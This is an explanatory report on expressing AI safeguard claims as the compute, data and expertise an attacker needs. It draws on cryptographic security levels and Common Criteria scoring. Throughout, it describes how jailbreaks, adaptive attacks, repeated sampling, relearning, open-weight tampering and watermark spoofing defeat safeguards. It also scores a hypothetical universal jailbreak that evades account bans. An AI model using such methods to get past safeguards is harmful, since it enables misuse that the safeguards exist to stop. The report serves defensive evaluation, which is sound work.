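# Stating AI safety claims as the compute, data and expertise an attacker needs to break them

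## Safety claims and the attackers they assume

AI developers add safeguards to keep people from misusing their models. They train a chatbot to refuse a request for help with a nerve agent, and a separate filter blocks the answer if the chatbot gives it anyway. Other safeguards try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, or put a hidden mark in its text so that readers can later tell that a machine wrote it. A safety claim is a statement, from a research paper, a developer or an outside evaluator, that a safeguard holds.

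Attackers range from a teenager with a free account and one afternoon to a funded team with specialists, rented processors and several months. A safeguard that stops the teenager may do nothing to stop the team, so a safety claim means little unless the reader knows which attackers it covers.

Research papers often state a safety claim as a near-zero attack success rate (ASR) on a benchmark. The ASR is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack succeeds, and the benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests that many research groups share. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. Their safeguard adds one fixed text, a harmful request followed by a refusal, to the end of whatever the user sends. They used requests from the benchmark HarmBench to test it against four attacks that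 fill the conversation with misleading material. On a small open model from Meta, the safeguard reduced the ASR from 77.0% to 0.0% for one attack and from 60.0% to 0.0% for another. The ASR for the other two attacks was 4.2% and 4.5% with the safeguard.

These are large drops, and the paper partly describes its attacker as someone who wants harmful output and can only converse with the model. It also lengthens one of the attacks from 32 planted examples to 256. But its threat model sets no limit on attempts, hours or money. A bare "near-zero ASR" omits even more, including who attacked, what access and skill they had, how often they tried each request, how long they kept at it, and whether they knew which defence they faced. Knowing the defence can be enough to overturn a result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks,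 meaning attacks designed or tuned for a specific defence. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates, but the adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

### The four parts of a threat model

Security researchers state their assumptions about the attacker in a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written when most robustness research concerned image classifiers, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. This report splits capabilities into access to the system and resources for the attack, which gives a threat model four parts: goal, access, knowledge and resources.

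The attacker's goal has to be exact enough to tell success from failure, because a safeguard can fail against an easy version of a goal and still withstand a harder one. An attacker might want any rude sentence, or a complete and correct laboratory protocol. They might want one answer, or a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompting technique that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain.

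Access is what the attacker can see and use. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture, parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and internal states, and can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. The other two levels are forms of black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. At one level, this includes the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word. At the other, it is only the finished text, as for an ordinary chatbot user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds a grey-box range between white-box and black-box access, which includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, so its attackers normally have white-box access.

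Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the safeguard. NIST includes this in its definition of white-box attacks, but an attacker with only a chat window may also have read the paper that describes the defence. Carlini and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the defender keeps only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, and assumes that the attacker knows the whole design. They consider withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum" that gives no reason to expect the defence to survive later attacks.

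The attacker budget consists of resources: compute, queries to the model, data, money, time and expertise. In older work on image classifiers, "budget" meant how far the attacker could alter an image. A typical rule capped the change to each pixel, because misclassifying an unrecognizable picture does not show a flaw in the classifier. Jailbreaking has no equivalent limit on what attackers can type, but in practice they are limited by the effort of finding something that works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists resources among the conditions that a threat model for jailbreaking has to specify. However, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) observes that safety benchmarks usually fix the number of queries and treat all queries as equal, although the compute behind different attacks can differ by orders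 of magnitude.

A stated threat model also protects the defender. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a paper claims only that a defence withstands changes to an input up to a certain size, a larger change that fools the model is useful research but does not break the defence. By the same reasoning, a filter built for chatbot users is not broken when someone downloads the model and runs it without the filter. They also point out that a claim with no threat model tends to be either impossible or trivial to refute. Leaving out the attacker's resource limit has much the same effect. If somebody breaks a safeguard after three weeks of work and the claim specified no budget, readers cannot tell whether the claim was false.

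### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually measures the share of goals the attacker reached, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests. Each harmful request tested counts as one goal. If the attacker may try a request many times and needs to succeed only once, the rate rises with the number of tries, even if no single try is more likely to work.

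If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. When *p* is 2%, that chance is about 18% over ten tries and about 87% over a hundred. Even a *p* of 0.1%, which most people would call near zero, gives a chance of about 63% over a thousand tries.

A system that shows no failures in testing may still fail under repeated attempts. If a tester sends 200 different requests and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1.5% per try, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs has a 99.9% chance of passing a million random tests. An attacker could still find the failure, because attackers search for inputs that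 fail instead of testing at random.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and that every request is equally hard, and neither assumption is safe. The average one-try success rate therefore doesn't determine the success rate over many tries. Suppose the average is 2% across a hundred requests. If each request succeeds 2% of the time, a hundred tries at each will break most of them. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, a hundred tries at each will still break exactly two. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they varied how much randomness a model used in choosing its words. Over most of the range, the one-try rate stayed at around 20%, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed, because more requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one.

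An attacker with no skill can get harmful help from a model just by repeating a request. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without using any tricks. None succeeded when the model gave one answer per request. When it gave 100 answers per request, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running such models, an automated judge counted at least one answer as harmful help for half the requests. The share was about 42% in a rougher check by hand.

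This makes comparisons between papers less reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that had found one attack better than another, with attack success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring attack had sampled 392 answers for each request and submitted the most promising one, while the other had sampled only one.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how success is defined as well as on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The ASR was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. Most of the answers they reviewed from one of the models only translated the request back into English. A reader who wants to know how much effort an attack took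 therefore also needs to know what the attacker got from it.

### Four kinds of safeguard

Four research literatures make safety claims of this sort, about different safeguards and with different attackers in mind.

Jailbreak defences are meant to stop users from getting answers that a model's developer wants it to refuse. They include refusal training, protective instructions placed around the user's text, and filters on the input or output. A break is a prompt, or a method of producing prompts, that gets real help with a harmful request. Many of the same papers also discuss the related problem of prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email to turn a model against its user.

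Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as knowledge useful for making a pathogen more dangerous. The hope is that no prompt, however clever, can extract knowledge the model no longer contains. An attacker can break the claim by finding a prompt that elicits the knowledge, which shows it was never removed, or by restoring it through further training, called relearning. Much of the claim concerns how much data and training the attacker needs, since with enough of both anyone could teach the subject to a model that had never learned it.

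Tamper resistance concerns open-weight models, where the attacker has a copy and can change it. Tampering means altering the model's parameters or internal activations to remove a safeguard, most often with a little extra training. Tamper-resistant methods are meant to make the safeguard survive this. The defence fails if the altered model carries out the harmful task and still works well enough to be useful. The developer cannot cut off the attacker's access or count their queries, so the only obstacle is the compute, data and expertise that tampering requires.

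Watermarks are patterns in a generator's text, images or sound that are too faint for a person to notice but that a detector can find. They are used to show that content came from an AI model, or from a particular company's model. Attackers can break a watermark by removing it while keeping the content usable, or by spoofing it, which means putting the mark on content the model never generated so that the wrong source is blamed. A watermark may resist removal but be easy to spoof, so a claim of "robustness" needs to specify which attack it covers.

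### Three ways to word the claim

A developer or researcher who has tested any of these safeguards can report the outcome in three ways. The first is to call the safeguard "safe". Only a mathematical proof could support that claim, since tests cover only the attacks somebody thought of. The second, which is the most common in research papers, is to call it "safe against these attacks". This is accurate but narrow, and readers easily assume it covers attacks nobody ran. The third is to say that an attacker of a stated kind would need at least a certain amount of compute, data and expertise to break the safeguard. Cryptographers do roughly this when they give a cipher a security level, which measures the work that the best known attack needs.

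Ehghaghi and colleagues compare two models to argue for measuring the effort an attack takes. One writes a defamatory article on the first request, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. An evaluation that allows ten tries gives both a 100% attack success rate, although the second model takes ten times the effort to break. They argue that real attackers have limited resources, so increasing the resources an attack requires could protect people as well as making attacks rare.

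Other researchers have resisted stating safety claims this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, argues that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another that is otherwise equal, the slower defence is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to test whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but do not think a defence that takes a cluster of processors a day to break is close to that standard. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much computation a defence adds to an attack. A factor of ten does little to stop a patient attacker, while a factor of a billion does a great deal, and where AI safeguards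 fall between the two is an empirical question.

An attack that succeeded for $58 proves that breaking the safeguard costs *at most* $58. A minimum cost is much harder to establish, because it has to cover attacks that nobody has tried. The safety organisation FAR.AI now publishes both kinds of figure. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound instead. That bound holds for an attacker who combines known techniques at random from FAR.AI's own collection. The testers left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the bound does not cover them. A more skilled attacker may also do far better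 than random search. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 random combinations yielded 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 combinations chosen with expert guidance yielded 385.

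## How cryptography states strength as the cost of the best known attack

Like FAR.AI, cryptographers can't test attacks that nobody has thought of, so the work required by the best known attack is only an upper limit on the work needed to break a cipher. Engineers nevertheless treat it as a minimum when they choose key lengths, so their justification for doing so matters.

### Security levels in bits

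The security level is the base-2 logarithm of the work the best known attack needs, so each additional bit doubles the work. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, and if nobody knows a faster attack than trying them one by one, its security level is 128 bits.

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested 10^18 keys per second would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to try them all, or about 10.8 trillion years, roughly 780 times the age of the universe. On average it would find the key halfway through. The same machine would try all the keys of a 56-bit cipher in 0.07 seconds.

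A single number leaves out a lot about the attacker. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) used a fuller form, known as concrete security, in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*. A scheme is (*t*, *q*, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most *t* steps of computation and makes at most *q* queries succeeds with probability greater than ε. A query is a request for the system to use its secret key, for instance to encrypt a message the attacker has chosen. Theorists had often worked with a looser definition, which requires only that attacks become infeasible as keys grow and so gives no guidance on any particular key length.

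The limit on queries can matter more than the limit on time. Triple DES, an older cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits. In a common mode of use, two identical encrypted blocks leak information about the text behind them. After 2^32 blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, there is about a 39% chance that two of them match. A longer key would not help, because the leak comes from the block size. The only remedies are changing the key sooner or using a cipher with larger blocks.

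Cryptographers often combine an attack's running time *t* and success probability ε into one number, bit security, defined as the smallest value of log2(*t*/ε) that any attack achieves. An attack that takes 2^127 steps and succeeds half the time scores 128 bits, and so does one that takes 2^40 steps and succeeds with probability 2^−88. The score uses *t*/ε because an attacker who can keep repeating an attack needs that many steps per success on average. But the score depends on what counts as success. An attacker who wants any one of 2^40 users' 128-bit keys needs only about 2^88 guesses, provided they can check each guess against all the users at once.

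*On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (Micciancio and Walter, 2018) shows that the formula works well when the attacker searches for something, such as a key, but badly when the attacker has to answer a yes-or-no question. Take a generator that stretches a 128-bit secret seed into a long string that should look random. A coin flip tells its output from true randomness half the time, so the attacker's success is measured as an advantage over that. For any such generator, some fast test has an advantage of around 2^−64. With that advantage as ε, the formula gives the generator about 64 bits, even if finding the seed would take 2^128 steps. Micciancio and Walter's definition in effect squares the advantage for yes-or-no questions, which brings the generator back to 128 bits. It does this because turning a small advantage δ into a confident answer takes about 1/δ² observations.

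### Equivalent strengths and retirement dates

Cryptographic systems need very different key lengths to reach the same security level. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of NIST guidance, gives the equivalents below. The last column divides the number of attack steps by the speed of the machine that does 10^18 steps per second.

| Security level | Shared-key cipher | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Time for that many steps |
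|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits or less | Two-key Triple DES | 1,024 bits | 160–223 bits | 14 days at 80 bits |
| 112 bits | Three-key Triple DES | 2,048 bits | 224–255 bits | 165 million years |
| 128 bits | AES-128 | 3,072 bits | 256–383 bits | 10.8 trillion years |
| 192 bits | AES-192 | 7,680 bits | 384–511 bits | 2 × 10^32 years |
| 256 bits | AES-256 | 15,360 bits | 512 bits or more | 4 × 10^51 years |

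AES is the standard cipher for two parties who share a secret key. RSA and elliptic curves are public-key systems, in which each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. Attackers break these systems by solving a mathematical problem instead of guessing keys. For RSA, the problem is splitting a large number into its prime factors, and the best published method is so much faster than guessing that the number has to be very long. The best published general attack on an elliptic curve takes a number of steps close to the square root of the number of points on the curve, so a 256-bit curve gives about 128 bits of security.

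Earlier editions of the guidance defined a level of *s* bits as 2^*s* operations "of some kind". Barker and Barker explain that better attacks and the prospect of quantum computers have cast doubt on using one number for every type of system. For post-quantum systems, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, NIST uses five categories instead. Breaking a category 1 system must take at least as many computing resources as a key search on AES-128, and breaking a category 5 system at least as many as a key search on AES-256. The comparison covers attackers with ordinary computers and attackers with quantum computers. Because it measures one attack against another, NIST doesn't have to define an operation.

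These levels are maximums for an algorithm used correctly, and a system is only as strong as its weakest part. In an example from Barker and Barker, a 256-bit key encrypted with AES-128 provides only 128 bits of security. They also warn that people often break the rules for generating and handling keys, which can lower the level further.

NIST attaches dates to the levels. It no longer approves 80-bit systems for protecting federal data. Its draft companion rules would raise the minimum from 112 to 128 bits, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. NIST published its final plan for replacing RSA and elliptic curves in October 2026. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate these systems after 2030, meaning that users may keep them at their own risk, and forbid them under its standards after 2035. Certain sensitive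 federal systems have to switch by the end of 2030 or 2031, depending on the function. Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) points out that the 2030 date applies to every approved key size. A longer RSA key adds little protection against a large quantum computer. Regenscheid (2026) told a conference, while the plan was still a draft, that shared-key ciphers with at least 128 bits would stay approved.

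### How the price of breaking DES fell

The cost of breaking a cipher can fall even though its key length stays the same, as happened with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys, each 56 bits long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average.

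Government officials continued to defend the cipher, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, settled the argument by building a machine to break it. The machine cost less than $250,000, contained over 1,800 custom chips and tested about 90 billion keys per second. That July it found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. This was somewhat lucky, because it had tested only about a quarter of the keys, and a full search would have taken about nine days. Six months later the same machine, together with nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers, found another key in about 22 hours. NIST withdrew the standard in 2005.

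In 1994, Mitsuru Matsui recovered a DES key with far fewer steps than a full search, but his attack needed 2^43 blocks of text along with their encrypted versions, about 141 terabytes of data. Few attackers could have got that much matching data from a target. The 1998 machine was a more realistic threat because it needed almost no data, although it did far more computation. The best attack therefore depends on whether computation or data is harder for the attacker to get.

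### Choosing keys from projected attacker spending

After DES, designers needed a way to pick key lengths that would last. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) based key lengths on attackers' budgets. They judged that in late 1995 a key needed about 50 bits to resist a hobbyist with $400, 60 bits to resist a corporate department with $300,000, and 75 bits to resist an intelligence agency with $300 million. Going from 50 to 75 bits multiplies the attacker's work by 34 million, but the agency's budget was only 750,000 times the hobbyist's. Custom chips, which only a large budget can pay for, explain part of the difference.

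Lenstra and Verheul (2001), in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, turned this into a projection. They assumed that DES offered adequate commercial protection in 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. An attacker in year *y* can then do 2^((*y* − 1982)(2/3 + 1/10)) times as much work as one in 1982. To keep the same protection, the key needs

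56 + 23(*y* − 1982)/30 bits.

This gives 70 bits for 2000, 78 for 2010 and 90 for 2026. For RSA they added a third assumption, that better mathematics would halve the computation needed for factoring every 18 months, which gave 1,369 bits for 2010. They also noted that two systems that take equal computation to break may cost different amounts to attack, since one attack may need much more memory.

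The method's strength is that readers can see its assumptions and replace them. Someone who expects budgets to grow faster can change one number and get a new key length. The method accounts much less well for unexpected mathematical advances. For shared-key ciphers, Lenstra and Verheul projected hardware and spending but simply assumed that nobody would find a better attack. On that basis, their formula would keep a 128-bit key adequate until about 2075.

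### What backs the number

Much of that confidence depends on publishing the design. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Designers who follow this rule, now called Kerckhoffs' principle, can publish their systems for outsiders to try to break. If the design is secret, "the best known attack" may be only the best attack the designers thought of.

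Many systems also come with a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the system could use the same attack to solve a well-studied problem such as factoring. Some AI watermarks have such proofs. Concrete security measures how much strength the reduction loses. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway proved in 1996 that breaking a certain kind of RSA signature yields a solution to the underlying RSA problem, but with a success probability smaller by a factor of roughly the number of hashes the attacker computes. If the RSA problem has 128 bits of security and the attacker computes 2^60 hashes, the proof guarantees only about 68 bits for the signature. The signature may well be stronger than the proof shows.

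A reduction doesn't show how hard the underlying problem is, so cryptographers judge that mostly by failed attempts to solve it. Cryptographer Bas Westerbaan wrote in an online discussion, *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023), that cryptographers design systems in the hope that a break takes a minimum amount of computation, and that they have sometimes misjudged that amount because they did not know a trick. AES has been tested unusually well, whereas most AI safeguards are at most a few years old. NIST chose AES from 15 candidates in a three-year public competition, and researchers have attacked it ever since. The best published attack on the full AES-128, from 2011, takes about 2^126 steps, only about four times fewer than trying every key.

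Designers also add a margin of extra rounds. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview improved on the best seven-round attack, which dated from 2013. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), the new attack requires the attacker to choose 2^105 texts and obtain their encrypted versions. At 16 bytes each, that is about 6 × 10^32 bytes. The full cipher has three more rounds than the version attacked. This margin warns users before an attack reaches the full cipher, provided that attacks improve gradually and in public.

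### The cost of precomputation

In *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (2013), Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange found a gap in the formal definition, which requires that no attacker running in time *t* succeeds. Taken literally, this covers every program that could exist, including one that already contains the results of an enormous earlier calculation. The definition counts the time needed to run such a program but not the time needed to produce it.

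For a standard 256-bit elliptic curve rated at 128 bits of security, Bernstein and Lange described an attack that finds a private key in about 2^85 steps, using a table that takes about 2^170 steps to prepare. Nobody could ever prepare that table, and they stressed that the attack posed no danger to users. But the attack program exists in the mathematical sense, so the usual claim of 128-bit security for the curve is false as written. They also gave attacks of this kind on AES-128 and RSA-3072. They objected that a definition that leaves out the largest part of an attack's computation does not describe what real attackers can do.

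Rogaway had proposed one way around the problem in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006), which is for a proof to give an explicit recipe for turning any attack on the system into an attack on the underlying problem. The proof then covers attacks that people know how to write down, and a program that exists but that nobody knows how to write is no longer a counterexample. Bernstein and Lange discussed a similar restriction, as well as counting the size of an attacker's hardware along with its running time, which would raise the measured difficulty of storing and using a giant table.

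One could also defend the old definition as cautious. A system that withstands attackers when their precomputation isn't counted also withstands them when it is, and real attackers do precompute. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) describes an attack on an obsolete 512-bit method of agreeing on keys that many web servers still accepted. After a week of computation on one widely shared set of parameters, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute each. About 82% of the vulnerable servers used those parameters, so the week's work did not have to be repeated for each server. That week would be most of the computation for an attacker with one target, but an almost negligible share for an attacker with a million.

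It is probably most informative to report the stages separately. *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan, 2018) does this for attacks that use no special features of the curve. A reliable attack of this kind whose final stage takes *T* steps, with *T* well below 2^128, needs roughly 2^256/*T* steps of preparation. A final stage of 2^85 steps therefore needs about 2^171 steps of preparation, which is close to what Bernstein and Lange's attack uses. Their trade-off is thus close to the best possible for this class of attacks, and a claim that states both step counts is accurate whether an attacker has one target or many.

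### AI-found attacks and the numbers in 2026

In 2026, AI models began to change published estimates of the work an attack takes. HAWK, a signature scheme under consideration at NIST, is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview found in July. The Hacker News (2026) lists the company's new estimates of the work needed to recover a key. For HAWK-256, a small version, the estimate fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. It fell from 2^150 to 2^108 for HAWK-512 and from 2^288 to 2^182 for HAWK-1024, and both of these larger versions remain impractical to attack. The model took about 60 hours to develop and check the method, and the attack then broke two HAWK-256 challenge keys in a few hours on one server.

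The results Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 are harder to put into a table. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards faster and their keys smaller. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum attack that exploits this structure. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that three further papers strengthened the case for a slower alternative.

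*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of 21 cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimates that the new attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, and even those are out of reach. Because a standard's security level depends on the known attack that needs the fewest operations, the new attack doesn't change the levels of ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

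The attack changes how fast the number of steps grows with lattice size. For a structured lattice of size *n*, with everything else fixed, it takes about *n*^(*c* log *n*) steps for some constant *c*. If *c* were 1, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, while an attack that takes 2^*n* steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. The real attack has a far larger exponent, so it is useless at the sizes people use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* at 256 and get stronger by adding components, so the speed-up does not directly apply to their higher security levels.

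CIRG still expects better versions of the attack soon, and does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break. It advises users to keep moving to post-quantum systems, pick the highest level their application can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and make each scheme easy to replace. It also asks AI companies to publish their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems held and how much effort went into each. That record would support the next security level better than the absence of a published break does. NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

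Other findings from that week are still secret, and they may affect older systems more. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) gave operators a list of methods to look for, from which the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory still accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, although NIST's table rates RSA of that size and 256-bit curves equally, at 128 bits. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, is more cautious about the list because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each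 type, so an algorithm it leaves out is not necessarily insecure.

If Valsorda is right, the published level for those curves reflects the best publicly known attack, while a few companies and agencies know one that needs fewer resources. Outsiders cannot yet say how large the difference is. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's statement names no algorithms and does not appear to address the private disclosures. NIST does promise earlier retirement dates for the older public-key systems, only weeks after it had settled on 2030 and 2035.

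## Rating attackers by skill, time, access and equipment

A cryptographic security level counts machine operations and leaves out the skill needed to invent the attack, because cryptographers assume that every attacker has read the best published attack and can run it. AI safeguards usually take far less computation to break, and more of the effort goes into working out what to try. FAR.AI's search, for instance, found many more jailbreaks once experts guided it. That kind of effort has no natural unit, so a threat model that includes expertise has to grade it, as people who test safes and certify products have done for decades.

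### Burglary ratings for safes

The American testing company UL (formerly Underwriters Laboratories) rates safes by how long they withstand attacks by its own technicians. A TL-15 safe has to withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*). The tools include drills, hand tools and pressure devices. A TL-30 safe has to last 30 minutes against a longer list of tools that includes cutting wheels and power saws, and tests for the highest ratings add torches and explosives.

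The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, and the technicians can study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand. So the 15 minutes cover the time needed to carry out an attack that somebody has already worked out, but not the effort of inventing it. The test also covers only the door and front face, so the rating can be correct even if a burglar can cut through the back in five minutes.

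Fifteen minutes of resistance can be enough for a safe with an alarm, which only has to last until the guards arrive. Similarly, a modest delay may give a chatbot company that monitors its accounts time to notice an attacker and ban them. The publisher of an open-weight model can't intervene this way. Qi and colleagues, who study safeguards for such models, use the safe example to argue that developers who claim in general terms that a safeguard survives changes to a model must test it against every kind of change an attacker might make. Otherwise, they should state a narrower threat model, as UL does, and test thoroughly within it.

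### The Common Criteria points table

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which approved laboratories test the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. Its evaluators grade each attack by the "attack potential" it requires. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) calculates this from five factors:

| Factor | Points |
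|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4, then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two to six months, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

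Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient attacker knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands the underlying algorithms and can devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only when an attack needs expertise in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware tampering. Knowledge of the product is graded by how closely the developer guards it, from what anyone can find online to what only a few named employees know.

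The window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, measured in days and in copies of the product, since some attacks destroy the copy. If the attacker cannot get enough access, the attack counts as impossible in practice and receives no score. Equipment ranges from free downloads to specially built machines. Neither money nor motivation is scored separately. Very expensive equipment counts as bespoke, and evaluators consider motivation earlier, when they decide how much effort the product's likely attackers would be willing to make.

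The evaluators list the possible attacks, score each one on paper and try it out where the paper analysis leaves doubt. They then look up the total for every attack that works:

| Total | Attacker needed | Strongest attacker the product resists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated levels |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
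| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The working attack with the lowest total determines the result. If the developer claims that a product resists High attackers and an attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product fails. Several weaknesses together can justify a lower rating than any one of them would alone, since one may make another easier to exploit.

A certified product can have known weaknesses, provided they take more effort to exploit than the certificate covers. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that certifies products under the scheme, requires evaluators to report such weaknesses only if they fall in the next category up. It reasons that evaluators typically won't recognise anything much harder as a weakness. The certificate, like a security level, therefore reflects the best attack somebody found.

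Common Criteria departs from Kerckhoffs' principle by giving points for secrecy. An attack that scores 14 when the design is public scores 25 if the attacker needs critical inside information. Those 11 extra points are enough to move the product's rating from resisting Enhanced-Basic attackers to resisting High ones, and a leak would remove them all. An AI developer who used the table would get the same credit for keeping the workings of a filter secret.

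### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak

Suppose a consultant who has spent years writing prompts for language models finds a universal jailbreak of a commercial chatbot after six weeks of looking. She has read only public papers, has no inside information and has never trained a model. She goes through a dozen accounts because the company bans some of them, and she writes a program on her laptop to send variations of her prompts.

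| Factor | Lowest defensible score | Highest defensible score |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks: 7 | Six weeks: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 10 | 27 |

If the jailbreak scores 10 points, the chatbot resists only attackers rated Basic, but at 27 points it resists those rated High. The chatbot can then be certified despite the jailbreak, which counts as a residual weakness.

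Most of the gap comes from the window of opportunity. Under the method, an attack that needs at least a month of access counts as difficult and scores 10 points, but an attack scores 0 if the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies of the product. The company did detect the consultant, but a ban delayed her only as long as it takes to open another account. An evaluator could reasonably choose a score in between, which the method allows.

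A smaller question is whether her program is standard or specialised equipment. The table counts simple attack scripts as standard and more extensive ones as specialised, but doesn't specify how long a script must be to count as extensive. Her expertise is also debatable, because she is very good at getting results from models but may know little about how they work. If she also needed a chemist to check whether the chatbot's answers were correct, an evaluator could choose "multiple experts", which would bring the highest total to 29.

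Now suppose she posts the jailbreak online. It took six weeks of skilled work to develop, but anyone can now copy it within a day, with no expertise and an ordinary account, for a total score of 0 or 1. The rules for smart cards, in Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), deal with this difference more explicitly. They score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, partly because a published script makes exploitation so much easier, and then add the two scores because both phases make up the complete attack. For a jailbreak, the separate scores are more useful than their sum, since one person may identify the attack and thousands of others exploit it.

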